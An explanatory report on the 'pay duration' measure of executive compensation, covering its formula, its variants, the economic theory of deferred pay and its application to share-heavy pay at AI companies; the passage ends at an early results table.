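# Pay duration: measuring the time horizon of compensation, with estimates for AI lab staff

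## What pay duration measures and why it was invented

Pay duration is the average vesting time of all the parts of a pay package, in years, weighted by each part's share of the total. An award vests when the employee can leave the company without forfeiting it. Salary vests at once, so it counts as zero years, while shares that an employee must stay four years to keep count as four. Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues devised the measure in *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation* (2012) for senior executives of listed American companies, whose shares trade every working day. The same calculation works for anyone paid in both cash and shares, including staff at AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although their shares have been much harder to sell.

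Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Omar, each earn $400,000 for a year's work at the same company. Ruth gets all of it in cash. Omar gets $200,000 in cash and 2,000 shares worth $100 each when awarded, and 500 of the shares vest at the end of each of the next four years if he still works there. If the share price falls to $50 in the fourth year, Omar's last 500 shares are worth $25,000 instead of $50,000. If it rises to $300, they are worth $150,000. Neither change affects Ruth's pay, because she already has the cash.

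Omar's pay depends more on the company's distant future than Ruth's does, and pay duration measures the difference. His instalments arrive after one, two, three and four years, an average wait of 2.5 years. They make up half of his package and the other half has no wait, so his pay duration is 1.25 years, compared with zero for Ruth.

A third engineer, Lena, has the same cash and the same 2,000 shares as Omar, but all of hers vest at the end of year four. Her pay duration is 2 years. Before 2012, researchers mostly described executive pay by the fraction that came in shares and options, or by how much an executive's holdings gained or lost when the share price moved. On the day of the award, Omar and Lena score the same on both measures, because neither accounts for when the shares vest.

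### The vocabulary of staff shares

Lena's schedule is an example of cliff vesting, in which the whole award vests on a single date. Omar has graded vesting, in which the award vests in instalments. Technology companies often combine the two. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, a commercial guide from September 2026, describes the usual pattern as a four-year schedule with a one-year cliff, in which a quarter of the award vests after twelve months and the rest vests gradually over the next three years. An employee who leaves after eleven months gets none of the award. This schedule is still graded vesting, even though its first vesting date is called a cliff.

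Omar's award would most likely be restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. Usually the employee must stay in the job for a set time, but NerdWallet's *Restricted Stock Units (RSUs)* notes that some awards also depend on an event, such as a private company going public.

A stock option, unlike an RSU, is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option, called the strike price. Suppose Omar held options on his last 500 shares with a strike price of $100. At a share price of $150, he could pay $50,000 for shares worth $75,000, a gain of $25,000; with RSUs he would have the full $75,000. At a share price of $80, the RSUs are still worth $40,000, but nobody would pay $100 for an $80 share, so the options are worth nothing unless the price recovers before they expire. Kiplinger's *How to Handle Taxes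 on Company Stock* notes that a fall in the share price may wipe out options, whereas RSUs keep some value unless the company becomes insolvent.

Vesting also gives people a reason to stay in their jobs. If Omar resigns just after the second instalment, he keeps 1,000 shares and gives up the other 1,000. In *The role of deferred pay in retaining managerial talent*, Gopalan, Huang and Maharjan (2014) start from the premise that the more unvested pay an executive has, the more she loses by leaving early.

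### The worry about short-term pay

In the literature on executive pay, short-termism means excessive attention to near-term results at the expense of a company's long-term value. Suppose a chief executive earns a bonus on this year's profit and holds shares that vest in December. She could cancel a research project that costs $50 million this year and would earn several times that in eight years. This year's profit would rise by $50 million, and the share price may well rise too if investors cannot see what she gave up. She could then collect the bonus and sell her shares in January, and the company's owners eight years later would bear the loss.

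She can get a similar effect without changing any project. Accruals are the accounting entries that separate reported earnings from the cash a company has taken in. Managers have some discretion over them, which they can use to report earnings now that would otherwise appear later. Accruals must sum to zero over the long run, so later earnings come out correspondingly lower. An executive who has sold her shares by then keeps the benefit, while one whose shares vest in five years bears part of the cost. This is why Gopalan and his co-authors used abnormally high accruals as their main sign of a short horizon.

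The 2008 financial crisis made this a public argument. *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure* quotes former US Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner, who wanted executives' pay "tightly aligned with the long-term value and soundness of the firm". It is a plain-language summary from Olin Business School, part of the university where three of the measure's four inventors worked. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in 2010 that pay contracts put too much weight on short-term performance.

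There was also a serious case for short-term pay. Patrick Bolton, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong argued in 2006 that share prices in a speculative market can drift from a company's worth, and that existing shareholders may then do better if managers attend to the short-term price. The Olin summary adds that an executive whose rewards are all far off may take it easy, and that the results of her decisions may not be known until she has retired. A near-term reward at least keeps her alert to what the company needs now.

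Neither camp could say how short-term executive pay was. One person might consider a year short and another three years, and according to Gopalan and colleagues, no existing measure quantified the mix of short-term and long-term pay. The closest was an index that Brian Cadman, Tjomme Rusticus and Jayanthi Sunder introduced in 2010, which covered only options. Gopalan's team extended the idea to salary, bonus, restricted stock and options together, using newly available data on the vesting schedules of individual grants. The *Journal of Finance* published the final version as *Duration of Executive Compensation* (2014).

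Anjan Thakor, one of the inventors, told Olin that boards discussed how much to pay and how closely to tie pay to performance, but that they should also match how long people wait for their pay to the length of the company's projects. For example, he said, someone in charge of telecommunications transmission networks that take fifteen years to pay back should wait longer than someone who runs a consumer electronics business.

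### The idea borrowed from bonds

The word "duration" comes from the bond market. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower usually pays yearly interest, called the coupon, and repays the principal when the bond matures. The time to maturity overstates how long the lender waits, on average, to be paid, because the coupons arrive earlier.

In 1938 the economist Frederick Macaulay proposed a better yardstick, the weighted average time to the bond's payments. Each payment's weight is its present value, meaning what it is worth today once an investor has discounted it for the wait:

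D = [Σ t × CFₜ / (1 + y)ᵗ] ÷ [Σ CFₜ / (1 + y)ᵗ]

Here CFₜ is the payment in year t, y is the bond's yield (the annual rate of return that its price implies), and each sum runs over all the years to maturity. A bond that repays $1,000 in four years and yields 5% has a duration of exactly 4 years if it pays no coupon, because all the money arrives on the last day. Its duration is 3.72 years with a 5% coupon and 3.53 years with a 10% coupon. Macaulay likewise wrote that, of two bonds with the same maturity and yield, the one with the higher coupon is "an essentially shorter term loan".

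Macaulay does not seem to have thought duration was his main result. Poitras, in *Frederick R. Macaulay, Frank M. Redington*, a history of bond analysis, calls it incidental to a huge study of interest rates. The study drew on the prices of 150 railway bonds between 1856 and 1936 and made no significant use of duration in its empirical work. Professional investors began to use duration instead of maturity only in the 1970s, according to Kritzman (1992), *What Practitioners Need to Know…About Duration and Convexity*.

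The British economist John Hicks arrived at much the same quantity in 1939 as a measure of how strongly the value of a stream of payments responds to a change in the discount rate, and bond investors now use duration largely to gauge that risk. Pay duration, which its inventors call a "close cousin" of the bond measure, keeps only Macaulay's original sense of an average wait. It replaces a bond's payments with the parts of a pay package, and payment dates with vesting dates. Omar's 1.25 years therefore does not measure sensitivity to interest rates.

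The analogy is also loose because an ordinary bond's weights are based on payments fixed in advance, whereas Omar's are based on what his shares were worth on the day of the award. By the time the shares vest, they could be worth a tenth of that or ten times as much.

### When vested shares cannot be sold

Gopalan and his co-authors assumed that executives can sell their shares, or exercise their options and sell, as soon as they vest. This is roughly true for staff of a listed company. In a guide to employee stock plans, UBS defines the vest date of restricted stock as the date the holder can sell or transfer the shares.

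Suppose instead that Omar's company is private. After two years he owns 1,000 shares and would keep them if he resigned, but they don't trade on an exchange, and private companies commonly restrict sales to outsiders. He may also owe tax on the shares before he can sell any to pay it, which Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, describes as a familiar source of frustration at companies that stay private for years. Omar has broadly two ways to turn his shares into cash.

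The first is a tender offer, an organised sale in which the company or its investors buy shares from staff. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, such offers generally have a fixed price and are open for a limited time, and each holder decides whether to sell. If investors offer Omar and his colleagues $150 a share for one month at the end of year two, he can sell his 1,000 vested shares for $150,000, or keep some or all of them and hope for a better price later. He normally can't sell his unvested shares until a later sale, and he can't know when the company will hold one.

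The second way to sell shares is through a stock market listing, but insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing during which they may not sell some or all of their shares. Most lock-ups last 180 days, according to the US government's investor guide *Initial public offerings lockup agreements*. If Omar's company listed at the end of year five, he might not be able to sell any shares until the middle of year six, even though they were trading publicly. Terms vary a good deal. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and the rest in stages.

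Both routes matter at AI companies because so much of the pay there comes in shares. OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 employees in 2025, and its accounts show £87 million in salaries and £168 million in share-based pay. From these figures, Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) calculates that about two-thirds of the total was in shares that staff could not sell on an exchange. The £168 million is an accounting expense for the year, not cash that staff received. OpenAI has been relatively generous with company-run sales. Wilson counts at least eight in five years, worth more than $9 billion to its employees, whereas Anthropic, a younger company, held its first in May 2025. The companies, rather than their staff, chose the dates of these sales.

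Employees have a reason to stay until their shares vest, because leaving earlier would mean losing the shares. Vesting removes that reason, but until they can sell the shares, their wealth still rises and falls with the company. If Omar resigns after two years and joins a competitor, he keeps a financial interest in his old employer's long-term success for as long as he cannot sell his 1,000 shares. Pay duration treats those shares as if he could have sold them on the day they vested.

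The inventors knew that pay duration would understate how long-term a person's incentives are if that person faced restrictions on selling shares. Among listed companies, they could treat these restrictions as roughly random, adding noise to a comparison of many firms. At a private AI company, the restriction applies to every employee who holds shares, so it lowers all of their figures, especially for those with more of their pay in shares.

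The measure can also assign very different durations to nearly identical awards. Suppose two private companies each grant 2,000 RSUs over four years, hold no tender offers, and list at the end of year five with no lock-up. At the first company, the RSUs vest with time alone, and their average vesting time is 2.5 years. The second company also requires a listing before any RSUs vest, so they all vest at the end of year five. The measure gives the second award twice the duration of the first, although employees who stay at either company can first sell shares on the same day. That day is the award's access date, the first date on which it is both vested and saleable.

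## The formula, its variants and its assumptions

Gopalan and colleagues calculate pay duration for a single year's pay as follows:

Duration = [(Salary + Bonus) × 0 + Σ Restricted stockᵢ × tᵢ + Σ Optionⱼ × tⱼ] ÷ [Salary + Bonus + Σ Restricted stockᵢ + Σ Optionⱼ]

All amounts are in dollars. An executive may receive several awards in one year on different schedules, so i numbers the share awards, j numbers the option awards, and each award has its own vesting time t, in years. The numerator multiplies each part of the package by its wait and adds the results. The denominator is the value of the whole package.

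Olin Business School illustrates the formula with a manager who earns a $500,000 salary, a $300,000 bonus and $200,000 of restricted stock that vests after one year. The numerator is $200,000 × 1 year and the denominator is her total pay of $1 million, so her pay duration is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

Olin's second manager is an example of how easily the denominator, total pay, can be wrong. She gets a $300,000 salary, a $100,000 bonus and $300,000 of options, of which $100,000 vest after three years and $200,000 after four. Olin puts her package at $1 million too, but the listed parts add up to only $700,000. Her pay duration is 1.57 years if only those parts are counted, 1.1 years if the missing $300,000 is cash, and 2.3 years if it is more four-year options. The same mistake is easy to make with staff pay when the total comes from one news story and the breakdown from another.

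### What goes into each term

Salary and bonus count as zero because the formula measures time from the end of the year, when the executive has already earned both. But for share awards it uses the full vesting period, whatever month the company made the award. An award made at the end of March with a three-year cliff counts as three years, although only two and a quarter remain at the end of December.

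The formula values restricted stock at the number of shares multiplied by the share price on the day of the award. Macaulay had to discount a bond's future payments to find their present value, but a share's price is already its present value. Later changes in the share price don't affect the weight. If the price of Omar's shares triples the day after the award, they make up three-quarters of his package instead of half, and a fresh calculation would give 1.88 years, but his pay duration for that year remains 1.25.

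Options are harder to value. Omar would gain nothing by using an option to buy a $100 share for $100 today, but the option is still worth something because the price may rise before it expires. Gopalan and colleagues use values from the Black-Scholes formula, the standard method, which uses the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share price tends to move (its volatility). For Omar's option, with five years left, volatility of 50% a year and an interest rate of 4%, the formula gives about $48. A $200,000 award would therefore be about 4,150 options instead of 2,000 shares. If they vested on the same dates as his shares, Omar's pay duration would still be 1.25 years, because the measure counts time only until vesting, even though he might sensibly wait years longer before using the options.

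Some awards depend on company performance. In the inventors' sample of 37,304 share awards, 59% were for a fixed number of shares that vested with time alone, and 35% came from long-term incentive plans, in which the number of shares depends on later results. For these plans, the formula uses the target number of shares. If an executive will receive 10,000 shares at $50 each for meeting a three-year profit target, but could end up with none or with 20,000, her award counts as $500,000 with a wait of three years. For the remaining awards, where the number was fixed but vesting depended on results, the inventors assumed that everything vested at the end of the performance period. They acknowledge that this leaves out the option-like character of such awards, whose size and timing nobody knows in advance.

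### Awards that vest in instalments

As written, the formula fits cliff vesting, where the whole award has one wait. For an award that vests in equal annual instalments over t years, the inventors replace t with (t + 1)/2. One t-th of the award vests after one year, another after two, and so on up to year t, so the average wait is

1/t + 2/t + … + t/t = (1 + 2 + … + t)/t = (t + 1)/2

because the whole numbers from 1 to t add up to t(t + 1)/2. For a four-year award the answer is 5/2, or 2.5 years.

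Many technology companies pay out more often than once a year. If Omar's award vested every quarter from the start, it would come in sixteen equal instalments, the first after three months and the last after four years. The average wait would be halfway between the first and the last, or (0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125 years. For any evenly spaced schedule like this one, the average wait is half the sum of the total length and the gap between instalments.

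With a one-year cliff, a quarter of the award vests after one year, and the remaining three-quarters vests in twelve quarterly instalments between 1.25 and 4 years, with an average wait of 2.625 years. The average wait for the whole award is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2.625 = 2.22 years, only about five weeks longer than without the cliff.

| Four-year award | Average wait (years) | Pay duration if the award is half of pay (years) |
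|---|---|---|
| All at the end of year four | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Equal annual instalments | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| One-year cliff, then quarterly | 2.22 | 1.11 |
| One-year cliff, then monthly | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| Quarterly from the start | 2.13 | 1.06 |

The measure's inventors had data on how long each award took to vest and whether it vested in equal instalments or all at once. Applying (t + 1)/2 to an award that vests quarterly overstates its average wait by about four and a half months. That matters little when comparing hundreds of companies, but a calculation for one engineer should use the actual vesting dates.

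### Counting everything a person owns

The formula covers only the pay granted in one year, so this report calls it the award measure. It can vary widely from year to year when a company makes large awards at long intervals. Suppose Omar's employer gave him 8,000 shares when he joined, vesting in four equal annual instalments, and no more afterwards. With the same $200,000 salary, his pay duration would be 2 years in the first year and zero in the second, although he would start the second year with 6,000 unvested shares.

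In their 2014 study of why executives leave, Gopalan and colleagues deal with this by adding the unvested awards of earlier years to the calculation, a version they call Duration-2. At the end of his second year, Omar still has 4,000 unvested shares, worth $400,000 at a share price of $100. Half vest after one more year and half after two, an average of 1.5 years. Including them with his $200,000 salary in the original formula gives a duration of 1 year instead of zero.

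The inventors had already built a broader alternative, the holdings measure, which takes in all of an executive's shares and options, including the vested ones. It also changes the weights. Each holding's weight is its pay-for-performance sensitivity (PPS), the number of dollars by which its value changes when the share price moves by 1%:

Holdings duration = [Σ PPSₖ,ₜ × t] ÷ [Σ PPSₖ]

The index k runs over the awards of shares and options, old and new, and PPSₖ,ₜ is the sensitivity of the part of award k that vests in t years. Holdings that have already vested have t = 0, so they add to the denominator but not the numerator. Salary and bonus drop out because they do not change with the share price.

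With these weights, options count for more than shares that cost the company the same. Omar's 2,000 shares gain $2,000 when the price rises from $100 to $101. The 4,150 options he could have had instead would gain about 77 cents each, or $3,200 in all. In a package that mixes the two, the options' vesting dates therefore affect the duration more than the vesting dates of shares with the same cost.

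The holdings measure can fall year after year while the award measure stays the same. Suppose Omar's company is listed, its share price stays at $100, and on the last day of every year the company gives him 2,000 shares, which vest in four annual instalments. His award measure is 1.25 years every time. At the end of year one, all 2,000 of his shares are unvested, and his holdings measure is 2.5 years. At the end of year two, he has 4,000 shares. Of these, 500 have vested and the rest will vest in one to four years, so the average across all 4,000 is 2 years.

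| End of year | Award measure (years) | Holdings measure if he keeps vested shares (years) | Holdings measure if he sells shares as they vest (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

In the last two columns, the Omar who keeps his shares has four times as many after ten years as the Omar who sells, but his pay duration is only a quarter as long. This is because pay duration was designed to detect the temptation to push up the share price now. The Omar who keeps everything could sell 15,000 shares tomorrow, so he would profit from a price jump this week, whereas the other Omar has nothing left to sell until the next instalment. The measure does not account for the possibility that someone with 15,000 vested shares plans to keep them for decades.

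A rising share price widens the gap between the two measures. Suppose the price jumps to $1,000 just before the fifth award, and the company still gives Omar $200,000 worth of shares. That is only 200 shares, compared with the 8,000 he has already received. His award measure is still 1.25 years, but if he has kept all his shares, his holdings measure is 0.67 years instead of 1.0. Early employees of a fast-growing company are often in this position.

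The holdings measure also needs much more information. The inventors had detailed vesting schedules only from 2006 on. For older awards, they inferred the schedules from the yearly fall in each executive's unvested holdings and assumed that anything still unvested at the end of 2010 would vest a year later. An outsider estimating the holdings of an AI lab's staff would have to guess more, including how many vested shares each person has sold.

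### Other versions of the measure

Pay duration depends on both how much of the package is deferred and for how long. Omar's 1.25 years could also describe someone who gets a quarter of her pay in shares that all vest after five years. The earlier index by Cadman, Rusticus and Sunder measures only the length of deferral. It is the average vesting time of an executive's options, weighted by the number that vest on each date. If both awards were options, the index would be 2.5 years for Omar's schedule and 5 years for hers. But it would also be 2.5 years for a chief executive with a $1 million salary and $10,000 of options on Omar's schedule, whose pay is almost all immediate.

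Kubick, Robinson and Starks (2018), in *CEO incentives for risk-taking and compensation duration*, extended the formula to every kind of award for which they had vesting dates. These included cash awards that vest over time and phantom stock, which pays cash in line with the share price without handing over any shares. Suppose Omar also receives a $100,000 retention payment on condition that he stays for two years. If it is entered as a bonus in the original formula, it counts as immediate pay and lowers his pay duration from 1.25 years to 1. If it is entered with its real vesting date, his pay duration rises to 1.4 years. When Kubick, Robinson and Starks also added pensions and deferred pay, for which they had to assume vesting periods, their conclusions about how boards set vesting schedules did not change.

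FCLTGlobal, a non-profit investor group that promotes long-term investment, proposed two further changes, one of which allows for executives' impatience. *The CEO Shareholder* (Paula, Gaspar and colleagues, 2023) cites a PwC survey of more than 1,000 executives who, on average, discounted deferred pay by 30% a year. At that rate, $100 due in three years is worth about $46 to them today. FCLTGlobal's *Toolkit*, which accompanies the report, therefore multiplies each award in the numerator by 1/(1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the executive's personal discount rate, and leaves the denominator unchanged.

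With r at 30%, the toolkit's formula gives Omar a pay duration of 0.59 years. This is no longer an average wait. If an executive is paid entirely in shares that vest after four years, every dollar takes four years to arrive, but the formula gives 1.4 years because it discounts the numerator and not the denominator. Discounting both, as Macaulay's bond formula does, gives 4 years for the executive and 0.77 for Omar. A more impatient person still gets a shorter duration, just as a bond with a higher yield does.

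FCLTGlobal's other change concerns holding periods, which forbid an executive to sell shares for some time after they vest. Paula and colleagues note that holding periods of one to two years have become more common in Britain. The toolkit adds the holding period h to the vesting time t and calls the sum the access period. Shares from earlier awards that have vested but are still under a holding period count as h years, whereas the inventors' holdings measure would count them as zero. Some companies instead require an executive to always own shares worth, say, six times her salary. Because this policy sets no date on which she may sell those shares, the toolkit leaves their access period undefined and suggests that users estimate it.

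The toolkit's example contains a slip. An award that vests in equal parts over three years has a duration of two years, and FCLTGlobal says that requiring the executive to keep the vested shares for two more years would lengthen the duration to three. By its own method, the duration would be four years, because the executive could sell the three instalments after three, four and five years. The figure of three probably comes from putting 3 + 2 = 5 into the (t + 1)/2 rule. That would be right for an award in five equal annual instalments, with the first saleable after one year, but here nothing is saleable until year three.

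Holding periods can greatly change measured pay duration. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has promoted a model of executive pay with long holding periods that, according to Paula and colleagues, last even beyond resignation or retirement. If an executive gets half her pay in shares that vest immediately but that she may not sell for ten years, her pay duration is zero when measured by vesting, the same as Ruth's, but five years when measured by access.

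### What the inventors left out

Gopalan and colleagues left out severance pay and post-retirement benefits, mainly because they could not get the vesting schedules. A pension that an executive keeps only after ten years' service may tie her to the company more firmly than any share award, but their measure does not count it.

Limits on selling vested shares matter more for AI companies, and the inventors admit that pay duration understates the time horizon of pay where such limits apply. They argue that this does not undermine their main result, a link between short pay duration and inflated earnings. If sales restrictions lead some executives to inflate earnings less, the measure will also understate those executives' horizons, which would weaken the observed link rather than create it.

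That argument does not help someone who wants to know how many years a particular person must wait. The holdings measure understates the wait even more, because it counts every vested share as money the owner could have tomorrow. If Omar's company had stayed private for all ten years and never held a tender offer, his holdings measure would still be half a year, even though he had never been able to sell a share.

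## Theory: how long should pay be deferred?

Even if early pay tempts managers to sacrifice the future, economists who have modelled the problem mostly advise boards against deferring pay as long as possible. Managers dislike both risk and waiting, so a company has to pay them more to accept either, and its shareholders may not want a long horizon.

### Why a company might mix early and late pay

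Gopalan and colleagues modeled this choice in their 2012 draft. A chief executive splits the company's money between a short project, which pays off after one period, and a long project, which pays off after two. She also decides whether to run the long project safely or to take more risk for a higher average return. The shareholders cannot see either decision. They want all the money in the long project, run the risky way, because they care only about the average return, but she also cares about risk because her pay depends on the outcome.

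Shareholders have to give a manager a stake in the results, or she will spend the company's money on perks. If every dollar she diverts costs the company $20, she needs a stake of at least 5% to lose as much as she gains.

If her whole stake is in the long project, she has no reason to put money into the short one, which suits the shareholders. But the stake also exposes her to risk. Say the long project earns $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, if she runs it safely, and $110 million, with a standard deviation of $50 million, if she takes the risk. In the model, the value she places on uncertain pay W is its average minus a penalty for its variance:

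Value = E(W) − (λ/2) × Var(W)

Here λ measures how much she dislikes risk. With a 5% stake, the risky version adds $500,000 to her average pay. If λ is 0.24, with pay in millions of dollars, the extra variance is as bad for her as losing $630,000, so she chooses the safe version. With a 3% stake, the risky version adds $300,000 and the extra variance is as bad as losing only $227,000, so she takes the risk. The gain and the loss are equal at a stake of about 4%, which is too low to stop her diverting money.

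Paying her only from the short project's earnings, which are certain in the model, removes the risk to her pay. But then she puts all the money into the short project, which earns less.

The shareholders therefore do best by cutting her long-term stake until risk no longer deters her, and adding enough short-term pay to stop her diverting money. She will put some money into the short project, but small amounts do little harm. Compared with the safe long project, moving a tenth of the company's capital into the short project loses 0.5% of the total, while moving all of it loses 50%.

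The best mix contains more long-term pay when the risky project offers more extra return for its extra variance. Gopalan and colleagues therefore predicted longer pay durations at companies with long-lived projects and shorter ones at companies with volatile cash flows. The prediction about long-lived projects also assumes that such companies get more return for each unit of added risk, an assumption they call reasonable.

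The case for mixing also depends on how much the manager dislikes risk. If λ were 0.15, she would choose the risky version even with a 5% stake, and long-term pay alone would be enough. Gopalan and his co-authors rule out this case by assumption. She is "too cautious" only from the shareholders' point of view, and people who would be harmed if the risky project went wrong might prefer her caution.

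### When shareholders prefer a short horizon

Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong argue in *Executive compensation and short-termist behaviour in speculative markets* that existing shareholders may prefer short-term pay when investors disagree about a company's value. Suppose half of a company's investors think a share is worth $80 and the other half think $120. The pessimists could push the price down by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. If short selling is difficult, they stay out and the optimists set the price. The price may even exceed $120, because each buyer also pays for the chance to sell later to someone more optimistic. Existing shareholders profit if managers feed this optimism, and short-term pay rewards managers for doing so.

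Gopalan and his co-authors based their 2011 draft on this argument. In their model, the chief executive divides her effort between real work, which raises the company's final value, and a "castle-in-the-air" project, which only makes the share price swing more widely in the meantime. She can sell some of her shares early but must hold the rest to the end. If the early price is too high she sells, and if it is too low she waits, so she gains from wider swings. The company gains too, because outside investors who overpay for her shares in effect cover part of her wages.

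She does real work only if

w₂/w₁ ≥ δτ/2 − 1

where w₁ is the number of shares she can sell early, w₂ is the number she must hold, δ is the size of the mispricing and τ is how easily she can increase it. If δτ is 3, she needs one held share for every two she can sell. If δτ is 4, she needs one for one. Up to some threshold of mispricing, the board gives her just enough held shares to meet this condition. Beyond it, the board gives her none and lets her build castles.

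The draft predicts that pay duration falls as mispricing grows. That is true of a company that crosses the threshold, but below it the formula implies the opposite, because greater mispricing requires holding more shares. The prediction therefore depends on enough companies being past the threshold.

There is some evidence for the broader argument. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets*, found that companies gave their chief executives weaker short-term incentives and longer pay durations after an American rule, Regulation SHO, removed constraints on short selling, as one would expect if overpricing had been part of the reason for short-term pay.

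### What the company learns by waiting

A loan officer may look good for years before the borrowers default. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019), in *Only Time Will Tell*, asked how long a company should wait to pay an employee whose work takes time to judge. In their model, the employee acts once, the company can't see what she did, and evidence about it builds up afterwards. Waiting gives the company better evidence, but she is more impatient than the company, so deferred pay loses value to her faster than it gets cheaper for the company.

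Suppose Ruth has to check a product before its release. Her employer offers a bonus that she receives only if the product has not failed by the payment date. The chance of failure is about 2% a year if she is careful and 10% a year if she is careless. After four years, the product has survived with a probability of 92% if she was careful and 67% if she was not, so carelessness cuts her expected bonus by 27%. In general, the cut is

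I(t) = 1 − S(t | careless) ÷ S(t | careful)

where S(t) is the probability of no failure by time t. The 2019 paper calls I(t) informativeness.

If the extra effort of careful work is as bad for Ruth as losing $20,000, a bonus due in four years must be worth at least $73,000 to her today to make that effort worthwhile, because 27.4% of $73,000 is $20,000. A bonus due in one year would have to be worth $260,000, because so few failures would have shown up by then. Suppose Ruth discounts future pay at 15% a year and her employer discounts it at 5%. A dollar due in four years is then worth 55 cents to her but costs the company 82 cents.

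| Wait (years) | Expected bonus lost through carelessness | What the bonus must be worth to Ruth today | Cost to the company today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | $260,000 | $287,000 |
| 4 | 27.4% | $73,000 | $109,000 |
| 7.3 | 44.4% | $45,000 | $94,000 |
| 12 | 61.7% | $32,000 | $108,000 |

The cheapest wait is about 7.3 years. In general, it ends when the percentage growth rate of I(t) has fallen to the gap between the two discount rates, which is 10 points here. If Ruth discounted at 30% instead of 15%, the cheapest wait would be about 3.5 years.

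Once the company can learn nothing more about Ruth's work by waiting, it gains nothing by deferring her pay further. Suppose careless checking raises the product's failure rate only in the first three years. Paying her after five years instead of three would raise the company's cost from $127,000 to $155,000 without giving her any more reason to be careful.

Competition for staff shortens the best wait. Suppose rivals' offers force the company to give Ruth a package worth $200,000 today. If all of it depends on the product not failing, a 10% cut is enough to offset her $20,000 of effort, so the wait needs to be only 1.3 years. AI companies that bid heavily for engineers may be in this position.

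The example assumes that Ruth's work makes a large difference to the outcome. If she were one of hundreds of engineers, and her carelessness raised the chance of failure only from 2% to 2.1% a year, a four-year bonus would have to be worth about $5 million to her. Long deferral is a much more practical incentive for the few people whose decisions can determine whether the company succeeds or fails.

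### Vesting dates and the fear of dismissal

A long vesting period can also backfire if the employee might lose her job before it ends. *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux 2011) models a newly hired chief executive whose ability nobody yet knows. The board replaces her if early results are poor, and she then forfeits her unvested options. To avoid this, she puts too much money into short-term projects that will impress the board.

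Laux proposes letting some of a chief executive's options vest early but barring her from exercising them until later. If the board fires her, she keeps those options, and their value still depends on how her long-term projects turn out. Cash severance would also reduce what she loses if dismissed, but it would not give her that long-term interest. Because early vesting gives her less to fear from dismissal, and therefore less reason to work hard, only part of the award should vest early. For a chief executive with a secure job, the usual case for long vesting still holds.

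Vested shares that staff cannot yet sell have much the same effect as Laux's restricted options. A private company may create this effect without planning to. An engineer with 1,000 vested shares and no buyer can object to a risky release, get fired, and still benefit if the company avoids an accident.

Deferral may also fail to prevent manipulation near the end of a manager's tenure. Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism*, worked out the best contract for a manager who can manipulate her own performance measure. The contract defers her pay, but she still manipulates more in her final years in office, when her pay becomes very sensitive to short-term results.

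### Two kinds of safety failure

Shares can give staff a reason to prevent a failure only if the failure affects the share price before they sell. Suppose Omar's company is listed and he sells each instalment of 500 shares at $100 as it vests. In his first month he skips a safety test, and the resulting failure halves the share price. If the price falls after three and a half years, he loses $25,000 on his last instalment, while Lena, whose 2,000 shares all vest after four years, would lose $100,000. If it falls in year five, neither loses anything.

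If the company were private and nobody could sell until year six, Omar would lose $100,000 in both cases, but his pay duration would still be 1.25 years.

The price can also fall before any harm occurs. If a journalist found out about the skipped test after eighteen months, and investors expected the worst, the price might halve at once. Omar would then lose $75,000, because three of his four instalments had not yet vested.

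A clawback, which is a right to take back pay, can keep staff exposed to later failures after they have sold their shares. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, report that British rules defer bankers' variable pay for at least three to seven years and allow clawbacks for seven to ten years in cases of severe underperformance. The rules covered 1,746 employees at Barclays alone. A similar rule could apply to Omar's failure in year five, but it would not change his pay duration.

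No length of deferral helps if the harm never affects the share price. Suppose the skipped test leaves a flaw that criminals use to defraud thousands of people, and nobody traces the fraud to Omar's company. The share price is then the same as if he had run the test, so I(t) is zero at every date. Holding his shares for ten years gives him no more reason to be careful than holding them for a week. If skipping the test also brought the release forward and raised the share price by 5%, his 2,000 shares would be worth $10,000 more.

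Many failures would fall in between. Suppose an accident costs other people $10 billion, and Omar's company, worth $50 billion, pays $500 million in fines and settlements. The share price might fall by 1%, which costs Omar $2,000 if he still owns all his shares. Even if a catastrophe bankrupted the company, his shares could lose at most their $200,000 value.

The same problem arises at banks. Shareholders who expect the government to rescue a failing bank do not bear the full cost of failure, so they want their staff to take more risk than is good for society. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that compulsory deferral leaves this motive in place, and that shareholders can respond by changing the size of bonuses or replacing them with salary. In their model, a moderate compulsory delay reliably makes bankers more careful only if they have good job offers elsewhere. A very long delay always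 makes them less careful, because inducing more care takes larger bonuses, which cost more to defer.

They would rather require shareholders to put more of their own money into the bank, so that the shareholders have more to lose if it fails. Making an AI company pay for more of the harm it causes to outsiders might have a similar effect. The share price would then reflect more of the cost of an accident, and employees who still held shares would have more reason to prevent one.

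## What studies of listed companies found

Since 2006, the SEC has required listed American companies to publish the terms of each share and option award to their top executives. Equilar, which sells data on executive pay, collects these terms from the statements companies send to shareholders. Gopalan and colleagues combined Equilar's records for 2006 to 2009 with data on salaries and bonuses, and calculated 35,084 pay durations, one for each executive in each year. The executives worked for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies.

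### How long executives wait

| Average, 2006–09 | All executives | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Award measure (years) | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| Holdings measure (years) | 0.61 | 0.46 |
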